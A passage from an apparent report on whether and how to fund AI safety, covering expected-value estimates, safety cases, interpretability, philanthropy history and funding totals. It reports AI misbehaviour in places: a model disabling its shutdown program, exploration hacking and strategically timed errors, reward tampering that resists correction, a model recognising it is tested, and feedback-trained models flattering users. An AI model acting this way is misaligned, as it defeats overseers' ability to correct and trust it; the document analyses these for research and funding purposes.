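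Developers do act on some findings easily. Nanda's team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown program when told it would be shut down before finishing a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated clearly that shutdown did, it always complied. Anyone using the model could make the same change with almost no effort. Getting a company to act on a finding is much harder if that means delaying a profitable product.

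A funder can also help people get jobs close to policymakers. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, reports that Open Philanthropy's technology policy fellowship placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators chosen to lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. The paper presents this as a worrying example of influence. The example shows that a funder can get people into relevant offices, but not that the fellow changed anything the senator did.

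### A chain of guesses

The chance that a programme prevents a catastrophe depends on several of these gaps. For example, a funder might pay $10 million to develop a test for deception in AI systems. The probabilities below are invented, and each is conditional on the steps above it having happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The test's results hold for later systems | 0.3 |
| A company or government adopts the test | 0.3 |
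| The results change a decision | 0.2 |
| That decision would be enough to prevent a catastrophe | 0.01 |
| A catastrophe would otherwise happen | 0.05 |

The product is nine in a million. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the programme saves an expected 72,000 lives at about $140 each, compared with about $4,100 per life saved with bednets.

Suppose a pessimist cuts each of the first four numbers to a third, giving 0.1, 0.1, about 0.07 and about 0.003. None of these looks unreasonable, but the product falls 81-fold, to one in nine million, and the cost per life rises to $11,250, which makes bednets the better buy. An optimist who triples the same four numbers gets about one in 1,400. The two results differ by a factor of 6,561, although each person changed the original numbers by only a factor of three.

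A funder can't use such an estimate to choose between two similar programmes. If a programme to draft legislation came out at one in a million, it would look nine times worse than the test for deception, but that difference is well within the error. A longtermist who thinks 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake might not mind whether the optimist or the pessimist is right, since even the pessimist's figure implies that the deception test saves 11 million of them in expectation. If the programme does no harm, she has a strong case for preferring AI work to bednets, but she still doesn't know which AI work to fund. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 0.001% for $1 billion would imply one in ten million for the deception test, close to the pessimist's answer, but they assumed a risk of 0.1% instead of 5%.

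The calculation also leaves out the chance of doing harm. Suppose a test wrongly indicates that a system is safe, as Anthropic's usual tests might have done, and a company releases the system sooner as a result. In the example, there is a 95% chance that no catastrophe would have happened without the programme. If the earlier release had a one in 1,900 chance of causing a catastrophe in those cases, the expected harm would cancel the entire benefit. This is why it matters that Muehlhauser and his colleagues couldn't agree on which goals did more good than harm. The calculation also omits some benefits, such as the people the programme trains and any smaller accidents it prevents.

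The exercise still shows what a funder can check. Before she pays for the test, she can ask companies whether they would use it, and a year later she can see whether they did. Researchers can try the test on each new generation of models. Nobody will be able to observe whether the 0.01 was right. A theory of change is much the same chain written in words, and it is most useful when it is easy to see whether the early steps have failed. For example, "The audit team at this company will run our test on its next model" is much better than "our findings will inform policy".

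### Working back from the catastrophe

A researcher can start from the disaster she wants to prevent and ask what someone would have to know to rule it out. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI sketches the safety cases developers might need for much more capable AI, then looks for the claims nobody can yet support. It hopes to turn these into problems that mathematicians and cognitive scientists can solve without working on the whole argument.

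*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies the method to training by debate. A developer who wanted to show that this training had produced a trustworthy system would have to defend four claims:

- the systems learned to play the debate game well;
- the game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well;
- the system behaves much the same way after its release;
- giving correct answers most of the time is enough for safety.

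The claim that a system learned to play well could fail if the system deliberately avoided trying strategies that training would have rewarded, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. The claim that mostly correct answers are enough can also fail. Suppose a system answers a million questions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong. If those 100 errors are spread randomly among questions about recipes and homework, they may do little damage. But a capable and deceptive system could save them for the 100 questions where they would do the most damage. UK AISI therefore wants ways to stop a system from choosing when to fail. One simple idea is to average many of its outputs, so that nobody relies on a single answer.

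Some of this research could be useful even if debate doesn't work. One commenter on the agenda expected debate to fail but thought the smaller problems were worth solving anyway. UK AISI believes there are already enough well-defined problems for ten times as many alignment theorists.

The method depends on getting the overall argument right, though, and UK AISI says that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems significantly more advanced than today's. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds significant limitations in the alignment field's work on safety cases, even in research that explicitly draws on lessons from established safety engineering. Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory counterproductive as a guide to machine learning research. They found that plausible verbal arguments poorly predicted which safety tests would differ from tests of general ability.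 Their finding is a good reason to distrust a long argument with no experiments behind it, but they did not examine safety cases, which are meant to identify the experiments an argument needs.

### Starting from present systems

The alternative is to improve the systems we have and hope that the improvements carry over. In the usual version of this approach, as a UK AISI researcher described it in the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, developers train a model on questions whose answers they can check, then use it on questions whose answers they can't and hope it does well on those too.

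Google DeepMind's interpretability team has adopted a more careful version. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. In December 2025 Nanda announced that the team had moved to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers pick a goal that matters for safety, such as catching a model that is secretly scheming. Then they find a *proxy task* that they can measure on today's models and that should show progress towards the goal. Anthropic's exercise with the hidden objective is one example.

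The team tries simple methods first, such as asking the model questions or reading its reasoning, and aims to know within about two weeks whether an approach is working. It still worries about choosing a bad proxy. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes that it ought to lie. The detector would do very well on a test of such cases but miss a model that deceives people strategically. Researchers should therefore ask whether success on the proxy would make them think they were closer to the goal.

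One commenter complained that large parts of the field no longer try to solve alignment, and that most of it is trying to write persuasive memos for politicians. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. They disagree about what kind of danger AI is. Fixing some faults helps if catastrophes mostly result from many ordinary ones, but even many small improvements might leave the risk almost unchanged if every sufficiently capable system would have the same unsolved problem.

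A safety case can depend on an assumption that nobody knows how to test, and a team can succeed at a proxy task without making anyone safer. Because these weaknesses differ, each approach can be used to check the other. UK AISI also does experimental work, and its *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks researchers to turn abstract alignment problems into measurable tasks. A funder could ask a team like Nanda's which claim in a safety case its result would support, and ask theorists which experiment could prove them wrong.

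### Safety work without an existential premise

Much AI safety research doesn't depend on any view about extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that tying the field to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt predictions of existential catastrophe resist safety measures in general.

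To see what the field studies, a review of AI safety research searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work on 1 November 2023. It looked for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning together with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and kept only those about designing, training, running or retiring AI systems. This gave 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. The review then removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give a clear safety motive, or applied only to a very particular use, which left 383, about one in seven.

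Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers: mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data that cause a system to make mistakes. Others included poor monitoring, attacks by hostile users and unsafe experimentation by robots and other agents. The least common was undesirable behaviour, such as a system resisting correction or tampering with its own rewards, and only some of the papers in that group discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of safety engineering in fields such as aviation.

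Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search favoured that conclusion to some extent. "Robust" is a common word in papers about noisy data, while the search excluded online forums and most unpublished papers, where people worried about existential risk do much of their work. They acknowledge these exclusions and say that the review may also miss recent developments. The review shows that a researcher can have good reasons to work on robustness or interpretability without believing that AI might kill everyone, but it can't show that work done for those reasons would also prevent a catastrophe. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say that existential risk still deserves attention.

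### AlgorithmWatch's objection to longtermist priorities

Loi and colleagues also take long-term risks seriously, but they object to the way longtermists set priorities. They think many people treat the arrival of superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to align it, so citizens never get to decide whether they want such systems, who should build them, or under what rules. This is a fair criticism of some AI executives, but less so of Carlsmith, who gave only a 65% chance that the relevant systems would become possible and affordable by 2070. The criticism matters for choosing programmes because a funder who pays only for alignment research assumes that somebody will build the technology and does nothing to help decide whether they should.

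AlgorithmWatch also accuses longtermists of false precision. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, it distrusts estimates of AI risk that rest on personal judgement, and it objects that multiplying them by vast numbers of future people makes every present concern look trivial. The 81-fold fall in the example above supports this complaint. Loi and colleagues add that longtermists may neglect dangers that develop in many steps. For instance, human rights violations might erode democracy, and cooperation might then fail, leaving the world unable to deal with existential threats. They admit that showing this bias exists would take more research. A longtermist could accept the example and fund work on democracy for the sake of the far future, although she would have to guess at each step, just as she does with AI.

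Their most serious objection is that counting lives only looks neutral. Almost everyone thinks extinction would be terrible, but adding up lives leaves no good way to include dignity or rights, which many people believe benefits to others can't outweigh. This is a strong argument against letting longtermism guide a public body with duties to particular people. A regulator that must protect job applicants from discrimination can't neglect them to help future generations. The objection is weaker against a private donor, who doesn't normally violate anyone's rights by funding one good cause instead of another.

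### What changes if the premise goes

Someone can reject longtermism and still fear an AI catastrophe that would kill billions of living people. Her research agenda would be almost the same as a longtermist's, though she would care less about outcomes that matter mainly to later generations. It would change much more if she set catastrophe aside and considered only the harm AI does now or could do soon.

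She would still want tests of models' hacking abilities, because criminals can use today's models. She would probably still pay for research on hidden objectives, since a system that deceives its users is a faulty product even if it never seeks power. She would have much less reason to fund proofs about supervising systems far more capable than people. She might instead fund projects like those of AlgorithmWatch, which develops methods for assessing how an AI system affects people's rights and investigates data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI. Its researchers also studied chatbots during elections in Germany and Switzerland, and found that safeguards against misinformation often failed to recognise regional candidates.

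Success would be easier to measure, because a researcher can count how many candidates a chatbot's safeguards miss, have the company fix the fault and count again. But some of this work would need less charitable funding, because companies already have a commercial reason to fix faults that annoy their customers. A donor would probably achieve more by protecting people who aren't customers, such as applicants rejected by an employer's AI system.

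The $10 million test for deception would also need a different justification. Without the last two steps in the chain, it has a 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 1.8%, chance of changing a decision. To cover the test's cost, that decision would have to prevent about $556 million of damage on average. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $14.2 million, so this is equivalent to preventing about 39 deaths, and a government might well approve the programme. But for the programme to save as many lives per dollar as bednets, the decision would have to save about 135,000 people.

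## Funding a field before its methods are proven

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends bednets, and Open Philanthropy, which later funded much of the work described above. For years he advised donors against supporting the best-known charity working on AI risk. He then made AI risk a major priority at Open Philanthropy, although nobody had shown that any method of reducing it worked. His reasons matter for the fourth premise, which requires programmes whose expected effect is good.

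In a post for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He still didn't think the Singularity Institute, a charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a strong opportunity for donors.

### Karnofsky's criticism in 2012

The institute expected someone to build an AI vastly more intelligent than people, and expected that AI to reshape the world to suit whatever goal it had. The institute therefore wanted to work out in advance how to give such an AI a goal that was good for humanity. Karnofsky published three objections to this plan in 2012.

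He doubted that anyone could trust the resulting theory. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people checked the finished theory before the institute switched the AI on, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. A small mistake in the goal, or in the AI's picture of the world, could be fatal, and nobody would have tested the theory beforehand.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a *tool*. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car and has no reason to trick the driver into taking a particular road. An *agent*, by contrast, carries out the action it has chosen. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default and feared that the institute was encouraging people to build agents.

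His third objection was that the institute's scenario was too specific. He thought it more than 90% likely that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant. Some of its work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before people used the internet.

The organisation itself didn't reassure him. It had few impressive endorsements, it had passed up chances to test its abilities, and in 2009, when its budget was $541,080, it had lost $118,803 to theft. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time and later joined Open Philanthropy, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or hadn't been clearly answered by the institute.

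Karnofsky concluded that the institute's work would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that any effect it did have would be harmful. He rejected the reply that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. But he considered reducing such risks a fairly promising cause, and suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a fund until better organisations appeared. He was disputing the fourth premise of the five-premise argument, and mostly left the first unchallenged.

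### What changed his mind

Karnofsky had given a lot of weight to experts' silence about AI risk. He assumed that a really important subject would have a community of qualified people working on it, and that AI researchers ignored the institute because they had strong counterarguments. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* describes how he lost confidence in those assumptions.

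In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly took no interest in the risks, or avoided the topic for fear of looking unserious, but they didn't seem to have specific reasons for dismissing it. Then Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message Karnofsky considered very similar to the institute's. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but it attracted much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that aligning the values of AI systems with ours was a real problem. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms compelling, and none of the researchers he read made his argument about tools. Reports from a conference in early 2015 finally persuaded him that there were no strong counterarguments. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

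Karnofsky also learned more about how researchers were building AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and he came to think this might make an agent much easier to build than a tool. He was right to give that possibility more weight, as the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face have since shown.

Karnofsky also changed his broader view that nearly all successful projects need *feedback loops*, in which people try something, see how it goes, adjust it and try again. After his colleagues examined 100 claimed philanthropic successes, he was surprised by how many foundations had achieved roughly what they planned with little feedback along the way. He was also impressed by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used fairly simple reasoning to argue for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts,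 long before most people accepted any of these.

Bentham is a weak precedent for a grantmaker, because we remember him partly for having been right. Karnofsky considered this selection effect but thought the successes were too frequent for it to fully explain them. Even so, Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, recommended more care with projects that lack feedback and had considerable sympathy for people who held his former views.

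He learned mostly about the danger rather than how to reduce it. If experts have no good argument that AI is safe, their silence is no longer a reason to dismiss the risk, but it doesn't follow that a grant can reduce it.

### What he still doubted in 2016

Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's case for funding work on AI risk in 2016. He gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, and he expected AI to do more good than harm overall. His biggest reservation had long been tractability. The technology might also be more than a century away, and work on something so distant and poorly understood could easily be futile.

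By 2016 he thought researchers could already do useful work on some technical problems. One was an extreme form of reward hacking, in which a system makes its reward sensor always report the maximum and resists correction. A solution might reduce the risk directly. Even if it didn't, more people with technical skills would have thought about the problem, and they might be useful later.

His staff tried to test these views on AI researchers and made a particular effort to find sceptics. They asked for 35 conversations and had 25. Most of the researchers hadn't spent much time thinking about the risks, and those with opinions seemed generally supportive. That was mildly encouraging, but a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

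Karnofsky still had doubts. He acknowledged that his forecast for transformative AI was highly debatable, and that he and his closest advisers might be reinforcing each other's opinions. Other people might already be doing all the useful work, or catastrophic accidents might prove fairly easy to prevent, making early research look like a waste. There were also few good grants ready to make, so the foundation mainly invested its senior staff's time that year. It planned a formal review after about a year.

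He also thought it would be easy to do harm. Publicity about AI risk could produce exaggerated news stories, which might lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. He did not list among his doubts the possibility that money for safety might help someone build more powerful AI sooner.

### Nine failures and a success

A funder can think a project will probably fail and still consider it a good use of money. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) said his foundation was open to projects with a more than 90% chance of failure if their expected value was high enough. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so he considered them equally promising. The approach resembles venture capital. In a talk published by Open Philanthropy (2017), Karnofsky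 described making ten big bets, nine of which fail, while the tenth does well enough to make the whole set a good investment.

His examples came from the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farming in poor countries, which many people believe started the Green Revolution, a rise in harvests that may have saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a philanthropist and feminist, paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Neither funder had strong evidence beforehand that the work would succeed.

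Karnofsky therefore didn't want to require such evidence. Somebody usually has to spend a lot of money to produce it, so a funder who insists on it will mostly support ideas that others have already funded. He also wanted few people to make each decision, because a large committee tends to choose what everybody can defend. He was willing to take advice from friends and consider funding them. He lived with people who shared his interest in effective altruism, and he thought he might lose some of his best ideas if he excluded them. His safeguards were to disclose such relationships to the people making the decision and to look hard for opposing views. An outsider would still find it difficult to tell whether a grant was unusually perceptive or a favour to a friend.

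It is hard to know whether this approach works for AI risk, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a grant prevented the way farmers could weigh the extra wheat. *How many hits does hits based giving get*, a post on the EA Forum, proposed a study of how often the foundation's bets succeed. For AI grants, such a study would have to measure a less important outcome, such as how many companies adopted a grantee's method.

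The comparison with venture capital also leaves out harm. An investor can't lose more than she puts in, but a grant can do more harm than good. Suppose ten ordinary $1 million grants do one unit of good each, for a total of ten. A bolder funder makes ten risky grants of the same size, of which nine fail and one does 20 units of good, so she does twice as well. But if two of her failures each did six units of harm, her total would be eight, which is less than the ordinary grants achieved. Karnofsky advised funders to consider the worst plausible result of a project as well as the best, and for AI that advice is at least as important as his tolerance for failure.

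### What a funder can learn

A failed project can also be worthwhile if it teaches the funder something. Suppose she spends $20 million exploring a new field. Ordinary grants yield one unit of good per $1 million, so she forgoes 20 units. The exploration has a 10% chance of revealing a way to spend another $500 million at three units per $1 million. That $500 million would then do 1,500 units of good instead of 500. A 10% chance of gaining 1,000 units is worth 100 units, five times what she forgoes. The exploration would break even with a 2% chance of success.

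Economists call this the *value of information*, and it comes entirely from making better decisions later. If the funder would spend the $500 million the same way whatever she found, the information would be worth nothing. The table shows how much the exploration is worth under less favourable conditions.

| Condition | Expected gain | After subtracting the 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 100 | +80 |
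| There is only a 1 in 10 chance that funders act on a success | 10 | −10 |
| The answer takes 15 years, and there is a 1 in 8 chance that it still matters by then | 12.5 | −7.5 |
| A trial passes 90% of good methods and 50% of useless ones | 0 | −20 |
| A trial passes 90% of good methods and 10% of useless ones | 45 | +25 |
| The same trial, but the bad methods do one unit of harm per $1 million | 0 | −20 |

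The 1 in 8 chance comes from the earlier example, in which transformative AI has an even chance of arriving in each five-year period. The last three rows drop the assumption that the funder can recognise a good method. Suppose 100 of 1,000 explorations find a good method. If the trial passes half of the useless methods, 90 good ones and 450 useless ones pass. Only one in six of the methods that pass is good, so spending on them yields an average of half a unit per $1 million, half as much as ordinary grants. The funder should therefore ignore the trial, which means she has spent $20 million without learning anything she can use.

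With the more accurate trial, 90 good methods and 90 useless ones pass. Funding them yields an average of 1.5 units per $1 million, which is more than ordinary grants yield. But if the other 90 do harm instead of nothing, the average falls to one unit, and the funder gains nothing by switching from ordinary grants.

An AI model can do well on a safety test by recognising that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A funder who judged a training method by such a result would overestimate the method. The review Karnofsky planned in 2016 could show whether good researchers wanted to enter the field, but not whether their work would reduce the risk. His calculation could still reasonably give some value to the people trained along the way.

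### Reasons on both sides

Someone might doubt that we can estimate a grant's expected effect at all. Philosophers call this doubt *cluelessness*, and in 2016 Hilary Greaves distinguished two forms of it.

The simple form applies to almost everything we do. If you go to one shop instead of another, you might delay a stranger, who then meets a different partner and has different children. Over centuries, your choice could change who exists. But you have no reason to think either shop leads to better people, so the unknown effects plausibly cancel out in expectation.

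In the complex form, there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Bednets save children, which could change the size of later generations, and a larger population might be good or bad for the people who come after. An AI safety fellowship produces researchers who may find ways to control AI, but some may help a company build a more capable model. Being unsure of the size of these effects doesn't mean we can assume they cancel out.

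A donor in this position might accept a range of probabilities as reasonable instead of settling on one. In 2021 the philosopher Andreas Mogensen examined a rule for such donors, under which a choice is wrong only if another has a higher expected value under every probability in the range. He argued that this rule might not require a donor to prefer an effective malaria charity to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants the wishes of seriously ill children. The malaria charity's effects on the far future are too uncertain for it to have the higher expected value under every probability in the range.

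The same rule would permit a donor to fund AI research even if some of her estimates implied that it did harm, but it would also permit her not to. The rule therefore doesn't support the original argument's stronger conclusion that funders should pay for AI programmes.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI research has an intended effect, unlike choosing a shop. They think it would be too pessimistic to insist that such work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They also doubt that any reasonable range of probabilities includes one on which AI spending saves only 0.001 lives per $100. They are more confident that nobody should hold that probability as a single best estimate.

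This reply works better against a donor who thinks the benefit might be small than against one who thinks the total effect might be negative. A grant can be more likely to succeed than to fail and still raise the risk on average, for example if it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by two in a million.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

In all these examples, the donor at least knows what might go wrong. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that our real position is worse, because we can't conceive of many of the futures that matter. He doesn't think intuition can make up for this, because it can't account for unknown considerations precisely enough.

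To prefer one action to another for the sake of all its consequences, he argues, we need a reason to think it would be better overall if we could add them all up. He thinks our understanding of the long-run consequences is too coarse to supply such a reason. He concludes that an impartial altruist should suspend judgement about which action is better.

In the invented example of the $10 million test for deception, the foreseeable effects lowered the chance of catastrophe by nine in a million. If effects nobody has thought of could change that chance by up to 20 in a million in either direction, a donor who treats good and bad surprises as equally likely still expects a benefit of nine in a million. DiGiovanni would ask what justifies that assumption. Without an answer, the donor knows only that the total is somewhere between a benefit of 29 in a million and a harm of 11 in a million.

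Greaves and MacAskill consider a similar objection. Like the imaginary Englishman who studied the Devil to save humanity, altruists in the Middle Ages might have supported the violent spread of Christianity instead of promoting science. Greaves and MacAskill accept that we could be making mistakes of this kind but don't think we need a different theory of how to decide. We already use simplified descriptions of the world, and we can add a category for everything we haven't considered. There may be better options that we haven't thought of, but we can still make reasonable judgements about the ones we have.

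Adding such a category includes unknown effects in the calculation, but the donor still has to choose a number for them. If she enters zero, she assumes that the good and bad surprises cancel out. Greaves and MacAskill would say that this can be a reasonable judgement, while DiGiovanni would say that it lacks adequate support. Neither side can settle the question by observation, because nobody has a record of how interventions affect the far future.

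Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, offered $7,000 in prizes for responses to DiGiovanni, plus up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive criticism. The competition led to the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) in August. One of the selected essays, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that it is unclear at what point our understanding of a decision becomes too coarse for us to trust our best guess. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to know exactly where that point is, but there can be clear cases without an exact boundary, just as some people are clearly tall even though there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. Our understanding of an AI grant's effects over a million years may be clearly too coarse in the same way.

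Another common reply is that people who act on a definite best guess do better in practice than people who treat their options as impossible to compare. *The Learning Trap*, a competition entry that simulates both kinds of decision-maker, describes the debate over this reply as stalled, with both sides relying on intuition. In a simulation, the programmer decides what counts as doing better and can see who achieves it, but a donor who cares about the whole future has no comparable way to measure success.

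DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) restates the argument and collects the replies he considers most promising. The argument also applies to bednets and to doing nothing, since both have consequences that nobody has thought of, so it gives an impartial donor who accepts it no reason to move her money from AI to malaria. She might set aside the effects she can't assess and consider only those she can. That would favour bednets, whose effect on child deaths is well measured, but she would need a principled reason for leaving out some consequences and not others.

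### Whether research and field-building avoid the problem

A donor who doesn't trust any current method could still fund research or save her money to give later. Refuting Greaves and MacAskill's case would therefore require showing both that nothing available now has more than a negligible effect on the far future and that nobody will ever find anything better.

Funding research or saving the money is a good answer to someone who thinks present methods are useless. It is a weaker answer to DiGiovanni, because research and saving have unforeseen consequences too. To claim that learning is better than acting, a donor has to compare the total consequences of each, and he says we can't make that comparison.

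Field-building looked like the safest choice in 2016. Karnofsky wanted to support work that would be useful in many scenarios, and one of his main goals was to increase the number of technically skilled people thinking about the risks of AI. His plans included fellowships for people who would study both AI research and the dangers AI might bring. But Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," later helped found Anthropic, which competes to build the most powerful models. People disagree about whether Anthropic makes the world safer, so adding researchers is not clearly good in every scenario.

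Research can still help with the dangers we have begun to notice. Once somebody suggests that safety grants speed up AI, a funder can study what earlier grants did and avoid repeating their mistakes. Some research also has fewer ways to go wrong. A historian who traces the effects of ten old grants is unlikely to advance AI much, whereas a programme that trains 500 machine learning engineers might. This doesn't fully answer DiGiovanni, since the historian's work could also have surprising effects, but it gives a donor who rejects his conclusion a sensible way to act on his warning.

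### Two investments in AI companies

Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million a year after Karnofsky listed his doubts, and he joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Moskovitz later invested his own money in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. According to Forbes India, both laboratories claimed at the time to focus intensely on safety, and Tuna says it wasn't yet obvious that either would make money. The Anthropic stake has since moved into a non-profit vehicle.

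Critics can argue that money and respectability from the people most worried about AI helped create two of the companies now racing to build it. The strongest evidence for this charge is what the companies became. If the race is dangerous and these early gifts sped it up, the funder contributed to the danger it wanted to prevent.

The defence is partly that the companies would have grown anyway. In 2016 Open Philanthropy noted that Elon Musk was already giving OpenAI significant funding and much of his attention. A board seat also gave Karnofsky some influence over a laboratory that others would otherwise have guided without him. He now works at Anthropic, and in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* he says a leading AI company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that competitors might copy, trying out policies that regulators could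 later require, and collecting information about what advanced AI can do.

Outsiders can check each of these, for instance by seeing whether competitors copy the measures. But the company has to build very capable AI to have this influence, and its competitors may work faster as a result. Karnofsky also has an interest in believing that his employer does good. That doesn't refute his argument, but it is a reason to rely on the record of what competitors and regulators adopted rather than on his assessment.

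Even a slight acceleration of AI progress could matter. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5% and, as Greaves and MacAskill guess, $1 billion of safety spending prevents 1% of catastrophes. Then $30 million spent on safety would lower the risk by 0.0015 percentage points. Suppose also that each year by which advanced AI arrives sooner adds one percentage point to the risk, because people have less time to prepare. A grant that brought advanced AI forward by about 13 hours would cancel the whole benefit, and one that delayed it by as much would double the benefit. Nobody could detect a change that small, so a funder has to judge the OpenAI grant by asking whether the money gave anybody influence over important decisions, and whether the laboratory would have raised the money elsewhere.

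### Training from human feedback

The hardest case is training models from human feedback, a method that plainly works. Developers show people pairs of a model's answers and ask which is better. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the original model to produce answers that score highly. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, even though a good backflip would be very difficult to define in code. They hoped the method would let people give AI systems goals that nobody could write down exactly.

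Training language models with human feedback turned out to be very good for business. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no such training. Later that year OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, and its success drew huge amounts of money into AI.

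The critics argued that safety researchers had made a powerful but awkward technology easy to sell. The investment that followed paid for more capable models, but the most serious alignment problem remained. People can reward only what looks good to them, so a system trained on their rewards may learn to flatter them or hide its mistakes.

Defenders reply that a model isn't safe either if it ignores instructions and produces abuse. They add that companies wanted useful products and would have found some way to make models follow instructions, perhaps a worse one. Researchers also needed a working method before they could study its faults. Debate, for example, is meant to make human feedback accurate on harder questions. Christiano has defended the research as a reasonable first step towards harder problems.

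The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because training on human feedback could have made each conversation with a model safer and also led to more dangerous models sooner. To choose between the two sides, we would need to know how much safety the method added and how much sooner it made AI profitable.

To help answer the first question, researchers could train two copies of one model, the first only on written examples of good answers and the second on human feedback as well. They would compare how much customers liked each copy and how honestly it behaved, especially on questions where the people giving feedback couldn't have spotted a mistake. If the second copy was more popular but no more honest on those questions, the critics would be right that the method mainly improved the product. If it was clearly more honest, and stayed so when researchers suppressed its awareness of being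 tested, the defenders would have strong evidence. Popularity alone would prove little because it mostly reflects general ability.

The same experiment also helps answer the second question. If the copy trained only on examples was nearly as popular, then human feedback probably wasn't essential to a product like ChatGPT, and research on it can't have sped up the industry much. Company records would be better evidence, because they could show how close other laboratories were to a similar product, whether they had copied the published research, and what persuaded executives to spend more. If a competitor with no connection to the safety researchers was six months from releasing something comparable to ChatGPT, the researchers' work brought such a product forward by about six months at most.

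Such records would come too late to change the 2017 grant, but before making the next one, a funder can similarly ask whether AI companies would develop the safety method without her money. If the method helps sell their products, they probably would, and her money may only help them sell those products sooner.

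## What the next dollar buys now that money is arriving

The argument's fifth premise is that extra money still buys additional useful work on AI risk. That was easier to believe in 2021, when the one major foundation Greaves and MacAskill could cite was spending under $30 million a year on AI risk. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, more than 11 times that foundation's annual spending.

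### Money spent and money promised

Coefficient's commitments to this work grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts Coefficient's 2025 total at over $400 million, perhaps because it includes policy grants that Coefficient's figure leaves out. It estimates that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026. Its figure for all giving in 2017, about $9 million, can't include that year's $30 million grant to OpenAI, so these totals depend on what counts as AI safety.

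The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 11 funders, with best guesses of how much each gives. These guesses add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice because funders give through each other. Coefficient provides more than half of the total in both years.

Much of this money is committed but not yet spent. Redwood Research's latest grant is more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three. Some of the money committed in 2026 will therefore pay for work in 2027 and later. Resolution's $160 million is also partly conditional.

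The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has made larger promises, but mostly for other purposes. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor announced at least $1 billion over a year for life sciences, jobs, communities and what the foundation calls AI resilience. Resilience covers children's use of AI, defences against biological threats and the safety of AI models. The bulletin's guess is that about $250 million will go to AI safety in 2026. Another $50 million went to 163 community organisations, including arts groups and local newspapers, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

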